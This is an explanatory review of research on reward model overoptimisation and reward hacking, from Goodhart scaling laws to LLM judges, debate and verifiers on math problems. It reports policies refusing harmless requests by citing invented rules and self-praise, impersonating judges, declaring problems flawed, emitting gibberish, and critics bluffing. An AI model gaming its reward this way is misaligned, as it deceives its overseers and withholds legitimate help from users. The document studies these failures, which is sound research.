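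Their last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, for any positive information budget, there is a proxy within that budget and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than an ignorant policy. This matches the rising part of the curve in the triangle. The theorem doesn't give the right level of pressure for a particular reward model. Finding that level takes experiments with a stand-in for gold reward.

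## Experiments that use a second model as the true objective

To find where gold reward peaks, researchers have to measure it at many levels of optimisation pressure. The reward differs only slightly between neighbouring levels, so human labellers would have to make a very large number of judgements for each curve. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a model in place of the labellers.

A large reward model, the *gold model*, labels the better output in each pair. Researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. They then optimise a policy against one proxy and score the policy's outputs with the gold model. Because the gold model both supplies the labels and serves as the true objective, the proxy gap comes entirely from what the proxy failed to learn.

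Researchers usually pick a gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, just as a large gold model is too complex for a small proxy to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares this set-up to the training of models such as GPT-4, in which a large proxy imitates people.

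### Two curves for gold reward

The gold model in the 2022 experiments was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score, and the team kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters; the team left out two smaller ones that did little better than guessing. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and optimised it by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty.

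With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, since KL behaves like a squared distance. The average gain in gold reward then follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β sets how quickly the returns shrink. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, with a steeper slope than α. Gao and colleagues attribute that difference in slope to the regressional Goodhart effect, and β mostly to the extremal Goodhart effect.

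Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose that best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of one standard deviation of gold reward. Reaching that peak takes about 147 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so few people who use best-of-n will ever lose the whole gain.

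Reinforcement learning reaches the point of no net gain much more easily. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when KL is about 20 nats, and falls to zero when d, the square root of KL, is 2.72 times its value at the peak. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore have lost all its gain by about step 2,700.

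Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the new gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small changes, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The experiments did not produce a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. In practice, developers see only that score. Without a gold model, they can't fit α and β, and the proxy's curve gives no clear sign that the gold score has passed its peak.

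### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the best-of-n runs, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small reduction in it can have a large effect. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

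More comparisons also raised gold reward and narrowed the gap, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. Extra training on the same comparisons did almost nothing. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, whereas one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Large proxies didn't get past the threshold much sooner than small ones. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to this set-up.

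Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would perform equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and data. They found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. If it were true in general, developers could choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set. Two studies from 2026, described below, found that this fails when the judges differ in how they learned to judge.

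The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This was unexpected, because one would think a stronger policy finds a proxy's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small and weak by current standards.

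### The KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early.

The KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL distance but not true reward, so the gap between the two was larger with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

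The penalty apparently can't raise the peak. Early stopping is still useful, though, and it may account for most of the benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues got from both of their penalties.

The formula for reinforcement learning suggests what might. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a fresh proxy for each. Every stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so all k together gain

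d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single run. With the numbers used above, four stages would add 1.24 to a gain of 0.90. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left it as a prediction.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). It relies on a fact about the KL-penalised objective: if λ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy for a reward r gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ). Solving for r gives

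r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt

Every policy is the best policy for some reward, called its *implicit reward*. DPO inserts the expression for this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to predict the labellers' choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO leads to overoptimisation even though it never uses a proxy to score new outputs. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. As a stand-in for gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. GPT-4 had not labelled the training data, so here the training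 labels and the final scores came from different sources.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from their starting point. The runs with the weakest penalties often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. A developer who trains for one full pass, as is common, would have missed the best model. Similar curves appeared with another model and another dataset.

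The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. A quadratic function of d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which formula describes this better.

Model size had a larger effect than Gao and colleagues had found. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. The two results are easier to reconcile given that a DPO policy is also its own proxy. Making the policy larger therefore makes the proxy larger, and larger proxies had also helped in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

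This happens without any queries to a faulty judge because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the comparisons leave the policy badly underdetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. One labeller preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody compared C with anything. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives A and B 50% each or gives them 1% each and C 98%, even if C is nonsense.

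Real comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible replies. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, and often lowered the probability of the preferred sequence.

Length is a known weakness of DPO, but correcting for it did not stop the decline, so the policies must also have been exploiting other features. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward predicted human choices had no visible relation to summary quality, so a developer couldn't have used that accuracy to find the best checkpoint.

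### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues found a neat pattern for proxy size but none for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide a pattern for comparisons in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence is at most K.

Their model has a large pool of possible outputs whose gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each output suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the results of the M comparisons and then picks an output that suits the prompt. However cleverly it uses the comparisons, its average gain is at most

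σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain once by K and once by M. The bound by K uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Take f to be t times the reward above the mean, for some positive t, and let the second distribution come from the starting policy. That policy picks outputs without knowing their rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

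gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The bound in terms of M comes from counting outputs. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other output, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, it finds the largest reward among roughly 2pM normal draws. The same kind of calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, shows that this reward exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

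Aouad and colleagues also show that a method can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. It compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) outputs, which gives the full ranking of that set, and then picks the best suitable member. Noisy labels don't change this result in the long run, because the noise averages out in each output's share of wins.

The limit on the gain grows extremely slowly with more data because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With p = 0.1, the limit is 3.26σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.45σ for 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises it by 37%. Another hundredfold increase, to 10 million comparisons, raises it by 21%, to 5.39σ. The extra data do justify more optimisation. Between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons, the largest useful KL budget grows from 5.3 to 9.9 nats, equivalent to increasing best-of-n sampling from about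 550 samples to about 54,000.

The bound explains a plateau in gold reward better than a decline. Beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) the bound is constant, and a policy that made ideal use of the comparisons would stop improving. For gold reward to decline, the proxy must have learned something incorrect from the data, and the theory does not model such errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, the number of labelled pairs used to train the proxy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied the gold reward, labelled up to 300,000 pairs of outputs. Proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, the researchers applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2%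 of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

A line in log M, however, explained 99.0%. Over this range √(log M) and log M are almost linear functions of each other, so ten data points can hardly distinguish them. The square root fit the larger proxies better, while the plain logarithm fit the smallest proxies with noisy labels slightly better. Returns on data diminish steeply under either fit, which is the finding that matters in practice. This also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

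The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the best n for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would have to guess the right amount of optimisation, and would usually end up below the peak. Nobody can look up the value of p either, which loosely represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

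### Judges that reason before they score

The proxies described so far return a score directly. Many current judges are language models that write out their reasoning before scoring, which usually makes them more accurate on fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether they are also more reliable when used to train another model.

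The gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored replies to general instructions from 0 to 9. The proxies were judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold model's scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning as well as its scores (*distillation*), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold model's. Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these judges with GRPO.

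As in earlier experiments, most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned nearly the maximum score from their judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Using a larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. KL penalties of four strengths did not prevent it either, consistent with the 2022 result.

With distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. By the standard of every experiment described so far, this would count as a success, because proxy and gold rewards were both high, with hardly any gap between them.

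When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy with the highest scores had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited an invented rule that forbade them, then added text praising the refusal as correct, written as if by someone other than the policy. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. In one case, a user had asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success. The gold model gave the refusal 9 out of 9, and its written reasoning treated the invented rule as real and the refusal as appropriate.

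The gold model already had instructions to give very low marks to replies written to manipulate the score. The team rewrote these instructions several times to target this specific trick, without success.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard, a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a system's answers with those of a baseline model. The prompts and judging format differ from those used in training. On the creative writing section, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, behind only one of the 28 ordinary models compared, OpenAI's o3. A related policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of replies, scored 90.8% on that section and 86.2% on hard technical prompts, where it was less than a point behind o3. This policy had learned a variant of the trick, in which it invented extra requirements for the task that its own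 reply met.

Policies that started from the other two base models did much worse on the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the base models caused the difference.

Accuracy did not explain the difference between the judges. The table lists each judge's agreement with the gold model on a fixed test set, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and how the gold score changed.

| Judge | Agreement with gold model | Gold score late in training |
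|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold model's rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | high |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold model slightly more often than any distilled judge, yet policies trained against it overoptimised. The weaker of the two distilled judges was no more accurate than the reasoning judge trained without the gold model's reasoning. Distilled judges that wrote about 40 or 200 tokens per verdict led to lower gold scores than those that wrote nearly 1,000.

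Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold model's reasoning is essential for an effective judge. A less favourable explanation of the same result is that distillation made the judge no harder to exploit, and only stopped the gold model from detecting the exploitation. A judge that copies the gold model's reasoning probably copies its mistakes too, so a response that the judge wrongly scores highly is likely to get a high score from the gold model as well. The other judges make mistakes that the gold model doesn't share, so it can detect them.

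### The gold model is also a learned judge

The gap between proxy reward and the true objective has two parts:

proxy reward − true value = (proxy reward − gold score) + (gold score − true value)

The gap between a proxy and the true objective has two parts: the gap between the proxy and the gold model, and the gap between the gold model and the true objective. Experiments with a gold model measure only the first part, so they miss any error that the two models share. In the runs with distilled judges, the first part was close to zero, and the second made up nearly all of the gap.

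Gao and colleagues named as the main limitation of their design that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. They also warned that reward models may make correlated errors. Their appendix lists answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" that best-of-n selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy. With 10 samples, it selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it selected a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. One riddle is weak evidence, but here the gold model, which served as the true objective, ranked a wrong answer above the right one.

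A fall in the gold score is still fairly good evidence that outputs got worse, since the policy has no incentive to look bad to the gold model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a gold judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole gold curve up or down and could not bend it downwards while proxy reward rises, though they allow that the judge's errors might change along with the policy. The errors did change in the case of the deceptive refusals, and they pushed the gold score up, so a rise in the gold score is much weaker evidence that outputs got better.

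This problem especially affects comparisons between judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model that had learned from Reddit votes. The gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories not seen in training. Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict directly and others reasoned first, this time without copying anyone's reasoning. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

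This fits the earlier study's results for reasoning judges without distillation. It also fits that study's finding that a reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82%. Increasing the judge's size continued to help even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Raychev and colleagues found an effect of policy size. Against a reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130 and a medium one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. Stronger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but a large policy may also simply move further with each training step. The 2022 experiments accounted for how far the policy had moved by measuring KL divergence instead of steps.

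The gold model in this study and the judges that came out ahead all give their verdicts directly and belong to the same model family, so the judges' advantage could come partly from shared preferences. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the best outputs from two of the settings. It chose those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, whereas the gold model's scores, on the usual scale for such ratings, imply about 60. This result doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, but it gives little support to a difference that large.

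That second rating came from another learned judge in the same family, so it can't show which of the two was right. Output with obvious defects could also get high ratings. In one of the two settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the direct judge began with the same line.

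## Training against a judge on problems with known answers

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers measure accuracy without relying on a fallible gold model. A judge that never sees the answer supplies the reward, and researchers check the policy's solutions against the answer key. A wrong solution may convince the judge, but its final number still won't match the key, so fooling the judge can't raise the measured accuracy. In contrast, the policy with the invented refusals fooled both its judge and the gold model.

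Researchers can also use the answer key for a control run, in which they train the same policy on the same problems with the key as the reward. If accuracy rises in that run but not in the run with the judge, the fault lies with the judge rather than the policy, the problems or the training recipe.

The measurement has small errors, because a program has to find the final answer in the text before comparing it with the answer key. Wang checked 300 solutions that such a program had marked wrong but a judge had accepted, and 17 of them were correct.

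### A weaker judge for a stronger policy

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to model an older AI system supervising the training of a more capable successor. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and the team used half of them for training and half for validation. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and overtook the judge after a little training.

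To follow the judge's accuracy, the team counted the solutions it rightly accepted (TP), rightly rejected (TN), wrongly accepted (FP) and wrongly rejected (FN), and combined the counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a coefficient of 1, and a judge that guesses has a coefficient of 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.52. Suppose that later in training 70 solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 68 of them and 25 of the wrong ones. The coefficient drops to 0.25, while the acceptance rate rises from 70% to 93% and the reward rises with it.

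In the runs with the judge alone, reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily, and validation accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. Training against the judge therefore improved the policy's accuracy in mathematics by about six points before the policy began to exploit the judge. With the answer key as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

The policy's main exploit was to insert commentary into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an imaginary opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such text, and by 60% nearly all did. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This is a strong form of judge drift, because the new solutions made the judge check less.

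Measuring reward on problems outside the training set wouldn't have revealed the issue, because reward rose there too. The gap between training and validation reward was smaller with the judge than with the answer key. When the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap widened a lot with the answer key but only a little with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. They warn that a small number of hackable prompts might therefore have outsized effects.

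Two simple changes made the results worse. The first was to show the judge two solutions and have it pick the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. The second was to make the policy write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

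### Adding a critic

The change that did help was a form of *debate*, an idea Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The policy plays both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each, and trains in both roles at once. The solver writes a solution, the critic writes an objection to it, and the judge reads both before voting. The solver's reward is the share of the judge's votes that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

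With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closes 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The statistics slightly overstate the evidence for this figure. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with different settings and three runs without a critic, but had only one run with the answer key. They also treated several solutions to the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the difference look more certain than it is.

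The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's coefficient held up for much longer. Slower training could explain some of this. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so at any given step the solver had learned less about mathematics or about the judge. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because even late in training the solver did not show the exploits of the earlier runs, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

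Debate needed word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The team then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, stated them in the prompt and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three kept the contest balanced, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. A drawback of the limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and without such limits, debate training leads to hacking the judge by default. They point to concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics with a weaker judge, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

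Even with the limits, the critic argued against the solver instead of checking its work neutrally. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the critic earned reward only when the judge voted against the solver. Late in training, it rarely conceded a point, whichever prompt it had. It often identified steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

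Training against the judge also overrode the solver's instructions. When the team told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started very low but rose to about the usual peak during training. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to unlearn than a misaligned habit acquired in training.

A separate experiment suggests that the difficulty in debate lies in persuading the judge. The team froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

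The team also tried a weaker judge, with its private reasoning switched off and its verdict limited to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy quickly learned to fool this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy. Letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single objection. The extra turn brought no benefit with the standard judge. In these exchanges, the critic mostly bluffed, such as by inventing quotations from the solution, and the solver replied in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Debate may therefore keep a judge accurate without producing honest arguments.

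### How soon and how deeply a policy fools its judge

Wang compared judges on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by training two small policies against them, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. There were 12 pairings of policy and judge, including the run with a 3-billion-parameter judge described earlier.

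Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, and four points is about the standard error of the measurement. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Unlike the Gemini policy, these policies had no clear early phase of real improvement.

In the control run, which used the same recipe but rewarded matching the known answers, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judge was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. It may have learned little under any reward in so short a run, so its flat accuracy under the judges is not evidence against them.

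The policies looked better in the training logs than on the held-out test. In 11 pairings, accuracy on the solutions sampled during training rose early on, in one case from 51% to 74%. Training samples include some randomness in the choice of each word, whereas the held-out test always took the most likely word. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from samples settling on answers that were already the policy's most likely ones. The same thing happened early in the runs with true answers, so it is not a sign of hacking. However, a rise in sampled accuracy can look like learning when the policy's most likely answers have hardly changed.

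To compare judges, Wang set each one's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions. The *fooled fraction* is then

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts now, and F₀ is the share it accepted before training. The fraction starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong solution. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, F rose from 0.27 to 0.86, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81.

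The table shows the results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy started at 33%. The AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Judge | AUC | Steps until h reached 0.3 | Average h, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
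| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge to a lesser degree. Across families, size was a poor predictor, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up anywhere between 0.37 and 0.85.

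Wang and an AI agent read 220 solutions that fooled the judges. Most were fluent, confident answers with a wrong plan (127), an arithmetic slip (54) or a misread quantity (28). The solutions weren't unusually long, and the policies did not impersonate anyone. Small policies may not find elaborate tricks, and judges this weak could mostly be fooled without them.

Wang's main question was what sets the pace. Perhaps it is the gap in ability, so that a judge holds out longer the further it is ahead of the policy. Or perhaps only the judge's own accuracy matters. Wang measured the gap as

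logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x))

The gap is 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge and after about 45 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. If the gap determined how quickly this happened, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long. A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction.

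This counts against the gap explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to be conclusive. There were only two policies, and for each one the gap equals logit(AUC) minus a constant, so a more accurate judge always has a larger gap. Over all pairings, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, and the 95% interval for the difference extends to zero. Neither AUC nor the gap was clearly correlated with the number of steps until the fraction reached 0.3.

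The results also provide little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that worried Kenton and colleagues. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, but it came from a different model generation and solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The Gemini experiment with a weakened judge doesn't settle the question either, because weakening a judge reduces its accuracy and its ability relative to the policy at the same time.

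### Judges that see the reference answer

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined whether it is safe to train against a learned judge that can see the reference answer. They wanted such a judge because a rule-based checker may reject 45° when the reference answer is π/4.

In their hybrid design, a rule-based checker grades each answer first, and a small language model rechecks only the answers the checker rejects. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each checkpoint, the team sampled solutions to 1,000 training problems and used GPT-4o to compare them with the reference answers. GPT-4o's verdicts had agreed closely with two human annotators' verdicts on ordinary outputs. The team also measured the rule-based checker against GPT-4o, so the checker's gap could differ from zero here, unlike in the Gemini experiments, where it was zero by definition.

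The second opinion came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, either as released or after fine-tuning on correct verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of the model's acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. But the fine-tuned version, not the released one, failed. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped and diverged from GPT-4o's assessment, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish.

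The rule-based checker's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. At their best checkpoints, the policies averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with the rule-based checker alone, 57.3% with the untuned model added as a second check, and 55.6% with the fine-tuned one. Rejecting correct answers during training therefore lowered the policy's accuracy, and a learned model could recover some of the loss if the policy didn't exploit it.

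The same pattern appeared on two other datasets. The fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's at step 400 on a second mathematics set and after about 200 steps on a set of general science questions. The policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4% before training. The rule-based checker recognised fewer than half of the correct answers in this domain, yet the policy trained with it reached 41.4%. In this case, rejecting correct answers harmed the policy much less than accepting gibberish did.

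Huang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that fine-tuning makes verifiers more vulnerable. Training with two other fine-tuned verifiers produced no visible hacking. One of them, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The other writes out its reasoning, and on the second mathematics dataset the policy trained with it averaged 60.6%, compared with 58.7% for the policy trained with the rule-based checker.

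The untuned model was also vulnerable. In tests, it accepted meaningless symbols in place of answers about a quarter of the time, although the policy never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, one policy's failure to exploit a judge is little assurance that a stronger policy will also fail.

A learned component can also undermine an otherwise mechanical verifier. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone in which AI agents carry out tasks with email, calendars and other apps. Their verifier compares every action that changes something with the actions that human annotators specified. It checks items such as message identifiers exactly and uses a language model to judge whether free text is equivalent. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those it accepted were real successes, compared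 with 53% for a language model that judged whole attempts on its own.

When the team used an early version of this verifier as a reward, agents learned to exploit it on search tasks. The verifier checks only one action in these tasks, the message that gives the user the answer, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the language model judge. The agents filled their messages with increasingly complicated code. One task asked which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. The agent sent template code with nested conditions and no name in it, and the judge passed it. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a general check on the style of the message.

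### Process reward models as the whole reward

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which should help a policy learn where its reasoning went wrong. To use one as an outcome reward, developers must reduce the step scores to a single number, such as the last score or the lowest.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in this way on AIME problems. Its rewards rose above 0.9 out of 1, while it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The experiment shows that near-perfect scores are possible with almost no correct answers. It gives little evidence of how much accuracy such a reward can destroy, because a policy of this size could presumably solve very few of the problems to begin with. About 43% of the gain in reward came from style and disappeared when the researchers rephrased the solutions.

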